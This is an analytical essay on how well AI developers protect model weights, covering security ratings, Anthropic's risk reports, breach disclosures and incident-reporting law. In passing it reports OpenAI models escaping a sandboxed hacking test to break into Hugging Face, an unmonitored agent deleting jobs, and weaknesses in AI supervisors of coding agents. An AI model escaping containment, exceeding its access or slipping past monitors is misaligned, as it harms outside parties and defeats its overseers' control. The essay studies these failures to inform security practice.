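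### The December 2026 reviews

In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that SL3 was well below what it takes to stop a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do a lot more and should be required to. She also saw a mismatch between what they say about the risks of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity.

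Neuberger's complaint is that AI developers call their models dangerous but spend too little on guarding them. This isn't quite the same as saying they overstate their protection, because a developer that underspends may still describe its security accurately.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's characterisation of the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. Reuters said it could not verify the story. A reviewer without access presumably has to rely on published documents and interviews, and so could miss strong controls that the company doesn't disclose or, just as easily, weaknesses it hasn't noticed. The lack of access makes the rating less certain but doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by giving a reviewer access.

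attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. That may not be independent confirmation, since everyone outside the companies has much the same information.

A rating just below SL3 for Anthropic follows almost directly from what the company has published. RAND's SL3 includes protection against an employee with real access to the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3, as amended in May 2025, excludes anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still miss SL3, although their similar names make them easy to confuse. Rosen's remark would contradict Anthropic only if the reviewers had also found the company weak against criminals or corporate spies. Mehta suggests that they hadn't, describing the existing safeguards as possibly effective against attackers without state backing.

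According to Rosen, better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access. These measures could slow developers' research, which gives them a motive to believe that their present security is good enough, even if they never knowingly say anything false.

### What Anthropic concedes

In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its protections for model weights do not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine flaws that nobody else knows about. It added that no leading developer, including Anthropic, could stop such attackers. The most detailed outside account of the report's passage on weights is a security blogger's reading, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

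Anthropic also gave reasons to expect the problem to get worse. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies in quality. Models improve faster than defences do, so attackers gain on defenders. And as Anthropic closes other ways of getting at its models, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. For example, it checks customers more carefully and makes it harder to train a rival model on Claude's answers (distillation). A competitor who can no longer do that cheaply has more reason to steal the weights. This change in attackers' behaviour is an offset that doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic feeling safer.

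These admissions count against the charge of overstatement, because a company trying to look impregnable would be unlikely to volunteer them. The commentator thezvi had been sceptical of such reports, but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic was revealing a lot of alarming information it didn't have to disclose. thezvi approved on the condition that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it". A former member of Anthropic's security team is blunter than the company, and calls the problem "pretty bad", though quite solvable, in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

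Still, Anthropic risks little by admitting that it can't stop the most capable states, because nearly everyone in the field already believes this. Its claim about defending against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees could embarrass it if wrong, and its candour about states is only weak evidence that this claim is accurate.

Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account of its security controls. Anthropic lists ten, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone reaches the weights, a ban on running unapproved programs, and hourly logins for powerful accounts. It attached caveats to six of them but blacked the caveats out, and rud.is notes that the public version doesn't identify which six. An exception to the rule about hardware security keys might matter little, but if there is a large exception to the limit on outgoing data, a thief may not need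 weeks to copy the weights.

The best test of overstatement would compare a developer's public account with what it knows privately, and Anthropic tried something close to this. It gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of the Risk Report misrepresented or left out what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model took 24 minutes and described the section it reviewed as candid and largely faithful. But it called part of the section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for blacking out an informative incident entirely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

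It is unusual for a company to publish a review like this, but it is no substitute for an outside audit. Claude noted that it had a conflict of interest because it was reviewing its maker's assessment of models like itself. Its criticisms also concerned evidence about whether Anthropic's models pursue unintended goals, so we can learn little from them about the security of the weights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has been able to request an outside review since April, had not asked for one.

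### What other developers say

The other large developers have published fewer claims about their security that anyone could prove wrong. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company's leaders decide which safeguards are sufficient. The RAND levels in Google DeepMind's framework are targets and don't describe the company's current security. Meta's February 2025 framework promised measures against theft of its most dangerous models only as far as those measures were technically feasible and commercially practicable, so Meta could keep the promise at almost any level of security.

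xAI went further than the rest. In its risk management framework of August 2025, it stated that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. That amounts to a claim of something like SL3 against outsiders, without the hedging in RAND's own definition. xAI may have been right. But it published no test results to support the claim, and of the statements by these four companies it is the likeliest to be an overstatement.

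Vague statements can mislead people too. An official who reads that a company's safeguards are sufficient may assume the company has the level of protection they would expect from a responsible company.

### Habryka and the cloud providers

Anthropic runs its models largely on other companies' computers, including Amazon's and Google's, so copies of the weights sit in buildings that Anthropic doesn't control. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, the critic who had predicted that Anthropic would weaken its standards, argued that this probably violated Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard.

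Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka saw no exemption for a team working for a cloud provider. Such a team, backed by the provider's senior executives, could get physical access to the machines that run Claude, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights. If so, Anthropic wasn't protected against a kind of attacker it had said it would stop. The argument doesn't depend on any provider having tried this or wanting to, although Amazon and Google do develop competing models.

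Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. He gave no evidence that outsiders could check, and he didn't say whether the protections would work against the owner of the data center.

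Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, questioned Habryka's reading of the policy. He doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that almost nobody there did, but that the policy's definition of a sophisticated insider didn't depend on it. Anthropic defines such an insider by access to the *systems that process* the weights. A technician who is allowed to open a server cabinet has that access, even without permission to copy a file.

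The dispute depends on whether the cloud providers' staff count as Anthropic's insiders. If they do, Anthropic keeps its promise, but only because the promise leaves out many people at other companies, some of them competitors. Habryka thought hundreds of people might still have both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. If the staff don't count as insiders, they are potential corporate spies, and Anthropic has to be able to stop them.

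Karnofsky and Habryka didn't resolve this. Karnofsky said he wasn't convinced that his reading was the eccentric one, though he wasn't confident about it, and Habryka had some sympathy for how hard it is to get such definitions right. The facts that would help most also stayed private: how many people at the providers can reach the machines, and whether encryption keeps the weights unreadable to someone with physical access to a server.

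Habryka showed that two well-informed people could read the same published standard and disagree about whether it covered hundreds of potential thieves. A customer or a minister who hears only that Anthropic meets ASL-3 cannot know which reading is correct. Habryka did not show that Anthropic had lied or that its weights were easy to steal.

### How incidents became public

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and it did not tell the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it.

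The hacker apparently didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. OpenAI's reasons for silence would be sensible for an ordinary company, whose main duty after a break-in is to the people whose data it has lost, but they make less sense for a company whose own secrets could endanger others. The break-in was missing from the public record for more than a year, so anyone using that record to judge OpenAI's security lacked the most relevant fact.

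In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic tipped off the company that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They had used the key to run models they didn't need for their work. The route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, with no filters blocking dangerous biology. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get the weights, customers' data or access to the company's core networks.

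Anthropic responded quickly, to its credit, but its own monitoring had not caught the contractors. In another case described in the August report, unmonitored AI agents were working on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic discovered them only because one deleted a large number of jobs. thezvi makes a similar criticism of the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. Models in those tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI led it to review its records. Someone quietly copying a file might go unnoticed, because copying deletes nothing and may leave nobody in a position to send a tip.

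The most instructive of these incidents was the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, though it did not involve theft. Anthropic pays outside companies to supply people who talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 of these people held around 133 million exchanges with models whose filters were off. Someone had applied a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. The suppliers, not Anthropic, vetted these people, and Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 someone who wanted to make a biological weapon could probably have been hired.

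Afterwards Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from people whose job was to test the models with dangerous questions, and 62 from other people. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The gap began in the same month that Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, which included these filters. The announcement therefore overstated what the filters covered, apparently without anyone at the company realising it. Anthropic also missed the gap in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, which rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. It had not considered its human feedback platforms as a possible point of failure. In August it raised the rating from very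 low to low.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to deceive anyone in February. That makes the case more worrying as a guide to weight security, because the company said what it believed and was still wrong. The fault that caused the error had also switched off the log that might have exposed it. Anthropic concluded that other such problems, still unknown to it, were now more likely. Undiscovered problems are also more likely in its ten controls on the weights.

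Anthropic corrected its rating in the next scheduled report, more than three months after the filters came back on. That was faster than Microsoft, which took six months to correct its account of the stolen signing key. But anyone who relied on the February rating in May or June did so when Anthropic already had good reason to doubt it.

AI developers sometimes invite outsiders to find weaknesses in their security. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. The attempt was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). RAND assumes ten experienced professionals for an SL3-level operation, so it's uncomfortable that three people with a commercial model could get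 in at all. However, the break-in is not evidence that they could have copied OpenAI's model weights, which would have taken much more than getting into the company.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53 does not require AI developers to report every theft of model weights. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. As enacted, it counts theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, only if the result is death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence agency that stole a model and used it quietly for research would probably cause no injury that anyone could trace to the theft.

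New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report. The EU is stricter about theft itself. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of a model's weights, to the European Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, but Meta refused.

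In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) suggested that American law drop the condition about injury. Developers would have to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days of having facts that would make a reasonable person believe a theft had happened. That starting point matters a good deal, because suspicion can go on for a long time without proof. Developers would also have to test their defences regularly and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they had found and how far they had got with repairs.

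These deadlines don't help if the developer never notices the theft. The reports also go to governments, not the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and Anthropic wants the same for federal reports. Even if California's reporting requirement had been in force throughout, it probably wouldn't have covered most of the incidents above, because nobody took any weights and nobody is known to have been hurt.

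SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. That is fair, but it probably exempts the most likely kind of overstatement. Anthropic's February 2026 rating looks like an honest mistake of this kind.

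### What publicity gives an attacker

Developers have a reason to withhold some details of their security. rud.is reports that Anthropic's system for monitoring its own models has simple weaknesses, which Anthropic described only in the unredacted version of the August report to keep them out of search engines and the text used to train future models. That seems right, because an unrepaired weakness helps an attacker a lot and the public can do nothing with it.

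Developers can publish some details about their security with little risk. A state agency gains very little from Anthropic's admission that it can't stop state agencies. The names of the ten controls are hardly secret, since RAND has publicly recommended many of the same measures. Old incidents are even safer to publish once the developer has fixed the flaw, and publishing them can help other developers. Anthropic says it disclosed the filter gap partly so that others would check for the same mistake, but according to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

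The blacked-out caveats are a harder case, because information that would help a customer judge how well the limit on outgoing data works would also help a thief. It makes sense to show the details to someone who can keep them secret. Anthropic proposes that an independent evaluator read the unredacted report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were justified and whether the company's conclusions are sound. Anthropic could arrange this without waiting for a law. It also warns that companies would look for the most generous evaluator, and suggests that the government might assign evaluators at random.

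Disclosing security failures currently hurts developers. Anthropic published its failures and got bad headlines, while OpenAI did not publicize its 2023 breach and faced no consequences until someone told a newspaper. Readers who count known incidents will conclude that Anthropic is more careless, though it may just be more open. If customers and officials judge developers this way, other developers will learn to disclose as little as possible, and outsiders will know least about the companies that appear most secure.

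## Whether developers are prepared for a theft that succeeds

Anthropic has said that no leading developer can stop the most capable state attackers. Developers therefore need to notice a theft in time to interrupt it, and to know what to do if it is too late. If partial security makes developers complacent, this is the work they are most likely to neglect.

### Assuming that the intruder is already inside

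Companies used to defend a network mainly at its edge. Firewalls kept strangers out, and anyone who had logged in could reach a broad range of files and machines. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US standards agency NIST in August 2020, explains that under this approach an attacker who gets past the edge can move around freely.

The alternative, called zero trust, is for a company to treat its own network as no safer than anyone else's. Whenever a person or program requests a file, the system checks who or what is making the request, from which device, and whether they need the file. The premise is "assume breach". According to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred".

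If a thief logs in with an employee's password from an unknown laptop, an old-fashioned network will often let him in. A zero-trust system rejects the laptop and records the attempt. It also limits a thief who has taken over the employee's own laptop. He can open what the employee can open, but little else, and his unusual activity may set off an alarm.

NIST describes zero trust as a way both to prevent data breaches and to limit an intruder's movements. The NSA also wanted defenders to be able to assess the damage from a breach quickly, contain it and recover. Its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) repeats the advice to prepare for rapid response and recovery. A company that puts prevention first can easily put off this preparation, because it matters only once the defences have failed.

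The NSA also warned in 2021 that staff may tire of always assuming a breach, and that the benefits then shrink or disappear. Anthropic has seen a similar problem with its programming tool, Claude Code, which usually asks employees to approve a command that isn't on their list of allowed ones. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged this check weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. It thought this was probably because people become less careful when nearly all reviews turn up nothing malicious. Baggage screeners miss rare weapons for much the same reason.

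That is unusually direct evidence from an AI developer, but it concerns commands written by AI, and Anthropic inferred the cause without testing it. The company also has an AI supervisor check a sample of Claude Code's actions, and in an early test it caught 91% of 187 staged attacks. The supervisor flags about 10,000 items a week, which other AI models filter and summarise. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

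### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between an attacker's entry and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, but it was 122 days in espionage cases.

Intruders using one stealthy back door stayed in their victims' systems for nearly 400 days, according to *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of the findings (Kutscher, 2026). Organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90 days, so a victim may have deleted the record of how such a break-in began before learning of it.

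Victims of break-ins found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, according to Mandiant. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the other 14%. Attackers who announce themselves are often demanding a ransom, which someone stealing weights for a government has no reason to do. Outside organisations were the first to alert the victim in about 40% of the break-ins that the attacker did not announce.

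Outsiders can report a theft only if they see evidence of it, as they did with SolarWinds and the stolen Microsoft key. A state that runs stolen weights on its own computers leaves much less evidence, so many thefts that outsiders would normally report might go undetected.

Mandiant's figures also leave out undiscovered break-ins, so true dwell times are probably longer. But most of the victims weren't AI developers, which may watch their networks more closely than the average company.

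### Delay without detection

Under the earlier example's limit of one megabyte a second, defenders have about 23 days to notice a thief copying two terabytes of weights. Suppose they have the same chance *d* of noticing the copying each day. The chance that the thief finishes unseen after *T* days is then (1 − *d*)^*T*.

| Illustrative chance of noticing each day | Copying takes 1 day (23 MB a second) | Copying takes 23 days (1 MB a second) | Copying takes 230 days (0.1 MB a second) |
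|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% finish unseen | 31% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 89% | 32% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Slower copying and better detection multiply each other's effect, so making detection ten times better helps about as much as making copying ten times slower.

The two daily chances of discovery, 5% and 0.5%, are close to what Mandiant's figures imply. If the chance is the same every day, 5% gives a median dwell time of about 14 days and 0.5% gives about 138, a little more than the median for espionage. A developer that detected spies no better than Mandiant's typical client would lose its weights almost nine times out of ten, even with the speed limit in place. It should be able to do better, because a steady flow of data is easier to spot than an inactive intruder, but a skilled thief might hide the transfer in ordinary traffic.

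Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to limit outgoing data so tightly that the weights would be protected even if nobody noticed an attempted theft. If a model keeps its value for nine months, a two-terabyte file needs a limit of about 85 kilobytes a second, or roughly 14,000 words of plain text each second. That might be enough for a research group, but not for a service with millions of users. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest releasing only summaries, or experimental plans that weaker models outside the protected area can carry out. They concede that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

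### What the published controls do

In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten notable controls on its weights. Sorted by their main purpose, they look like this:

| Main purpose | Anthropic's controls |
|---|---|
| Prevent unauthorised access | A second employee's approval; approved programs only on staff devices; hardware security keys; approved devices only |
| Prevent an intruder from reaching or removing the weights | Separate network zones; hourly logins for powerful accounts; rejection of requests from unapproved locations; a block on storing weights elsewhere; limits on the speed of outgoing data |
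| Detect | Central monitoring with automatic alerts for unusual activity |
| Respond | None on the list |

Nine of the ten controls are mainly preventive, though the limit on outgoing data also makes a theft easier to detect. But five of the nine matter mostly once an attacker has stolen a password or got inside, as the "assume breach" principle recommends. Anthropic also says its programme includes measures to contain and repair incidents. A list of notable controls probably favours technology over plans and staff, so the blank row is weak evidence of neglect.

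OpenAI has published more about detection and response. In its technical report on the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI described decoys that alert staff to an intruder, alarms for unusually large transfers, and tools for shutting tests down quickly. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour by a model. In severe cases, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

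OpenAI aims these measures at its own models, but several of the measures could also catch a human thief. OpenAI wrote about them after an embarrassing detection failure, whereas Anthropic was describing how it protects weights, so comparing the two documents isn't enough to tell which company is better prepared. Google DeepMind's preparedness is even harder to compare, because the RAND levels in its framework are only targets.

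The SL5 draft also leans towards prevention. Thiergart and colleagues call for a network with no outside connections, and for protected areas within it where only tested and signed code can run. They also require two people with the highest clearance to be present in the rooms that house the network. For detection, they want motion sensors, closer monitoring of staff with more access, and tests of whether data can get out. Where sensitive material lies outside locked containers, someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

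The draft has no chapter on incident response. We can't infer much from that either, because the first version covers only measures that take years to arrange, and a developer can write a response plan in weeks. For monitoring and handling incidents, Thiergart and colleagues refer to existing US government controls.

### Passwords can change, but weights can't

The "assume breach" approach works best for a company that can repair its losses. Such a company can restore its files from a backup after a ransomware attack, or issue new passwords after a password theft. A backup doesn't help a developer whose weights have leaked, because it still has its own copy, and new passwords protect only the models the thief hasn't yet taken.

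For model weights, "assume breach" can mean two things. A developer might assume that an intruder is somewhere in its network but hasn't reached the weights, and zero trust is a good answer to that. Or it might assume that a rival already has the weights. It would then have to decide what to release and whom to warn, and work out how much of a lead it really has. A developer could be very well prepared for the intruder without having planned at all for a successful theft.

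Encryption might provide something like a password reset for stolen weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt protected data only inside the chip. Someone who copied an encrypted file of weights would then also need the keys. If the developer discovered the theft before the thief got the keys, it could encrypt its own copies with new keys and destroy the old ones, leaving the stolen file useless. But current chips fall short of what SL5 would require, and manufacturers need years to develop the missing features.

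### What a response could still achieve

If a thief is still copying a model's weights, the developer can cut the connection, and the partial copy may be of little use. If the copying has finished, the developer first has to find out which models were stolen. To do that, it needs logs that go back more than 90 days and an accurate record of where it keeps its weights.

The developer can then warn its government, even before it is certain of the theft. Officials who believe that their country is a year ahead may make different decisions once they learn that a rival has the same model. The companies and agencies that the stolen model could be used against also need time to prepare. A theft strengthens the argument for sharing the model with them, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, because withholding it no longer keeps it from the attacker.

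Noticing a theft early can greatly reduce the time the thief has to exploit flaws before they are fixed. Suppose the thief needs 30 days to get a stolen model running, and defenders need 120 days after the theft is noticed to fix the flaws the model can exploit. If the developer notices the theft at once, the thief has 90 days to exploit them. If the developer takes 122 days to notice, the median for espionage, the thief has 212 days.

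The developer's own plans should change too. The thief's method may also work on the next model, so it makes sense to keep that model off the same systems until the developer has found and fixed the vulnerability. Moving to much stronger protection would take longer. The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but that assumes years of preparation. A developer that started preparing only after a theft would be far too late to protect its next model.

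There is little evidence that developers have planned for all this. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and is adding rules on which events staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who may pause work, isolate systems or notify the people affected. Those are the right decisions to settle in advance, but the additions cover misbehaving models, not stolen weights. A theft raises further questions, such as how sure the company must be before it calls the government and whether a planned release should go ahead.

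Neither OpenAI's additions nor Anthropic's list of controls includes a rehearsal of a weight theft. The companies may well hold them in private, and they have good reason not to publish a plan that a thief could study. But a developer could safely disclose that it had held a rehearsal, who took part, and how long they took to decide to warn anyone.

### Who noticed first in July 2026

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In July 2026, models in one of these tests got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them complete their tasks. This wasn't a theft of weights, but it shows how long a leading developer took to notice that something had left its systems.

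The models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face was the first to notice. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion and that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. It didn't know whose system it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

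OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. An alarm at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July. On 20 July the company realised that its models, which had been reaching the internet since 8 July, were probably responsible.

OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw a model gain internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the models' activity knocked out an internal service, and investigators discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the models regained internet access the next day.

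The monitoring tool raised an alarm in June, but the people who received it misjudged it, as the guards at Y-12 did when they mistook protesters for maintenance workers. OpenAI's staff had even more reason to assume the activity was innocent, because the models were supposed to be hacking. Trust in the closed environment may have made them less worried, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish this. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signs could have prompted a faster response. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what the monitoring had missed when it expanded the system.

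The cleanup was also slow. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of models behind most of the attack had stopped and that the weights were locked down. On 29 July OpenAI found another version still running. If OpenAI struggled to find every running copy of its own model, it might also struggle to work out which copies a thief could have reached.

### Brundage's argument against despair

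Partial security can seem hardly worth the trouble if developers can't keep states out and may not notice when they get in. Brundage calls people who take this view "security doomers" and agrees with much of what they say, including that strong security slows research, that no company can risk falling far behind, and that companies' gradual improvements won't stop a sophisticated state.

Brundage proposes that developers focus on properly protecting the weights of their most capable models. They can leave many other models under ordinary security and accept that some research ideas will leak. The protection only has to make theft more expensive than building an equivalent model. Governments and companies could share the cost of developing the security technology, which would make it cheaper for everyone.

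Brundage cites nuclear weapons and the master keys that underpin secure websites as evidence that strong security can coexist with regular use. Neither comparison is very close. Stealing a warhead removes it, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Master keys are tiny and few systems need access to them, while a popular model's weights are in constant use on many chips. The stolen Microsoft key also shows that a large company can lose a secret of this kind. Still, the examples refute the idea that anything valuable and in use is bound to be stolen.

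Security that stops only criminals is also valuable. A state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, whereas a criminal might sell it to anyone or publish it. Keeping criminals out therefore prevents the widest misuse, even if a foreign intelligence agency still gets a copy. Obstacles that only slow a state down give defenders more chances to notice the theft. In the copying example, even a 0.5% daily chance of detection means a 23-day theft fails about one time in nine.

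Brundage's proposal includes detection. He wants well-funded experts to test the defences repeatedly, and he wants any data that doesn't fit an approved pattern to trigger a careful review. His argument doesn't require a developer to trust its defences more than the tests justify.

### Has prevention crowded out detection?

The leading developers are poor at detecting attacks and misuse. The victim of the July attack noticed it before OpenAI did, and Anthropic learned only from a tip that contractors were misusing its models.

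Weak detection isn't evidence that prevention has crowded it out, though. Detection would have to be weak because a developer was spending its effort on prevention or felt safe behind its defences. The closest thing to testimony of this is Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic underinvested in unglamorous everyday security while it concentrated on protecting weights. But everyday security includes a lot of prevention, so his worry is more about which defences the company chose than about prevention displacing detection.

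Some evidence suggests that developers have not become complacent. After the July attack, OpenAI strengthened its barriers and its monitoring. Anthropic says it limits outgoing data partly because a slower theft is easier to detect. Among the break-ins that Mandiant investigated, the share that victims discovered themselves rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025, which doesn't suggest that companies in general have stopped looking. But these figures cover many industries, and the mix of cases may have changed.

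A simpler explanation is that detection is hard in a research company. Staff and AI agents do unusual things all day, so a real intrusion looks much like an experiment, and a developer that stops work to check loses time to its competitors. It would face these problems even if it had no confidence in its defences.

If a developer turned out to have no plan for what to do after a theft, overconfidence would be a more plausible reason than cost, because planning takes a few senior people's time rather than new chips or buildings. But executives also put off unpleasant planning even when they know they may need it.

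## Officials' confidence in lab security and decisions about the AI race

Government officials' plans for the AI race may depend on how well AI developers guard model weights. Officials who think the weights are safe will expect their country's lead to last until a rival builds an equivalent model. They may therefore support faster development, which seems to extend the lead, and reject an agreement with the rival, which seems to give it away. But if the weights are easy to steal, faster development also gives the rival a better model.

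Confidence in lab security can support opposite policies on the AI race. Greenblatt's idea that the US government could secure one to three years for safety work makes sense only if rivals can't copy the best model in the meantime. Officials who expect a theft could also favor either policy.

| What officials believe | Why they might speed up | Why they might slow down |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is secure | Each advance stays at home, and an agreement would give up an advantage | The country can spend part of its lead on testing without a rival overtaking it |
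| The lead will leak | The country should use its best model before a rival copies it | A stronger model would soon strengthen the rival too, so an agreement is worth more |

What officials think of lab security is therefore not enough to predict their policy. To blame a decision on false confidence, one also needs to know how they reasoned from their view of security to that decision.

The earlier toy model gives an idea of how much security a cautious policy needs. Suppose the leading country pauses for six months to test its best model, while a rival makes four serious attempts a year to steal it. If each attempt has a one-in-four chance of success, the rival has a 39% chance of getting the model during the pause. If each has a one-in-twenty chance, this falls to about 10%. Partial security can make a short pause a reasonable gamble, and officials would be wrong to reject one by assuming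 that theft is certain. But overconfidence in security is dangerous for cautious officials too, because if nobody notices a theft, the rival can build on the stolen model while the leading country is still paused.

### What Washington has said and done

American officials have known for years that model weights need protection. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), AI companies voluntarily committed to investing in safeguards to protect their unreleased weights from hackers and insiders.

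In a short passage of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asked defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with commercial AI developers so that the companies could protect themselves. It set a much stricter standard for data centres used for military and intelligence work, which must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". So officials did not think ordinary commercial security was good enough for the government's own secrets. They may have thought it was good enough for the companies' models, or they may have been reluctant to regulate.

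The plan also warns that foreign adversaries will probably soon have models as risky as current American ones. That warning is hard to reconcile with confidence in a lasting lead, whether officials expected rivals to steal the models or build their own.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises as an effort to harden government systems against AI-enabled risks and to strengthen AI security with the private sector. The order's opening (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) attributes America's lead to its industry's talent and to light regulation. Officials who believe this can be confident about the lead without having any opinion about weight security. They could argue that a thief who might get one model would still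 lack the industry that will produce the next one.

Alarm grew quickly after that. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the government issued a directive about Anthropic's models ten days after the order. The reasons included a disagreement over a possible jailbreak of Fable 5 that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic had launched the model three days before the directive.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers were attacking its "ad-hoc" strategy. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* describes a voluntary process for reviewing the security risks of leading models before release. Only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, know the details. The process may include strict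 requirements for protecting weights, or none.

Six companies signed a public accord in September that covers "robust internal controls" and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December, officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the accord's four main goals and gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. The request for auditors suggests that officials don't fully trust the companies. But the accord isn't binding, and former officials such as Neuberger think the government should require better security.

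### Distillation and the British testers

U.S. officials have complained most prominently about distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned federal agencies that groups based mostly in China were copying American models this way. The same month, Yusuf Mahmood testified to a House committee on China about both distillation and ordinary espionage, and urged the government to act before the threats grew.

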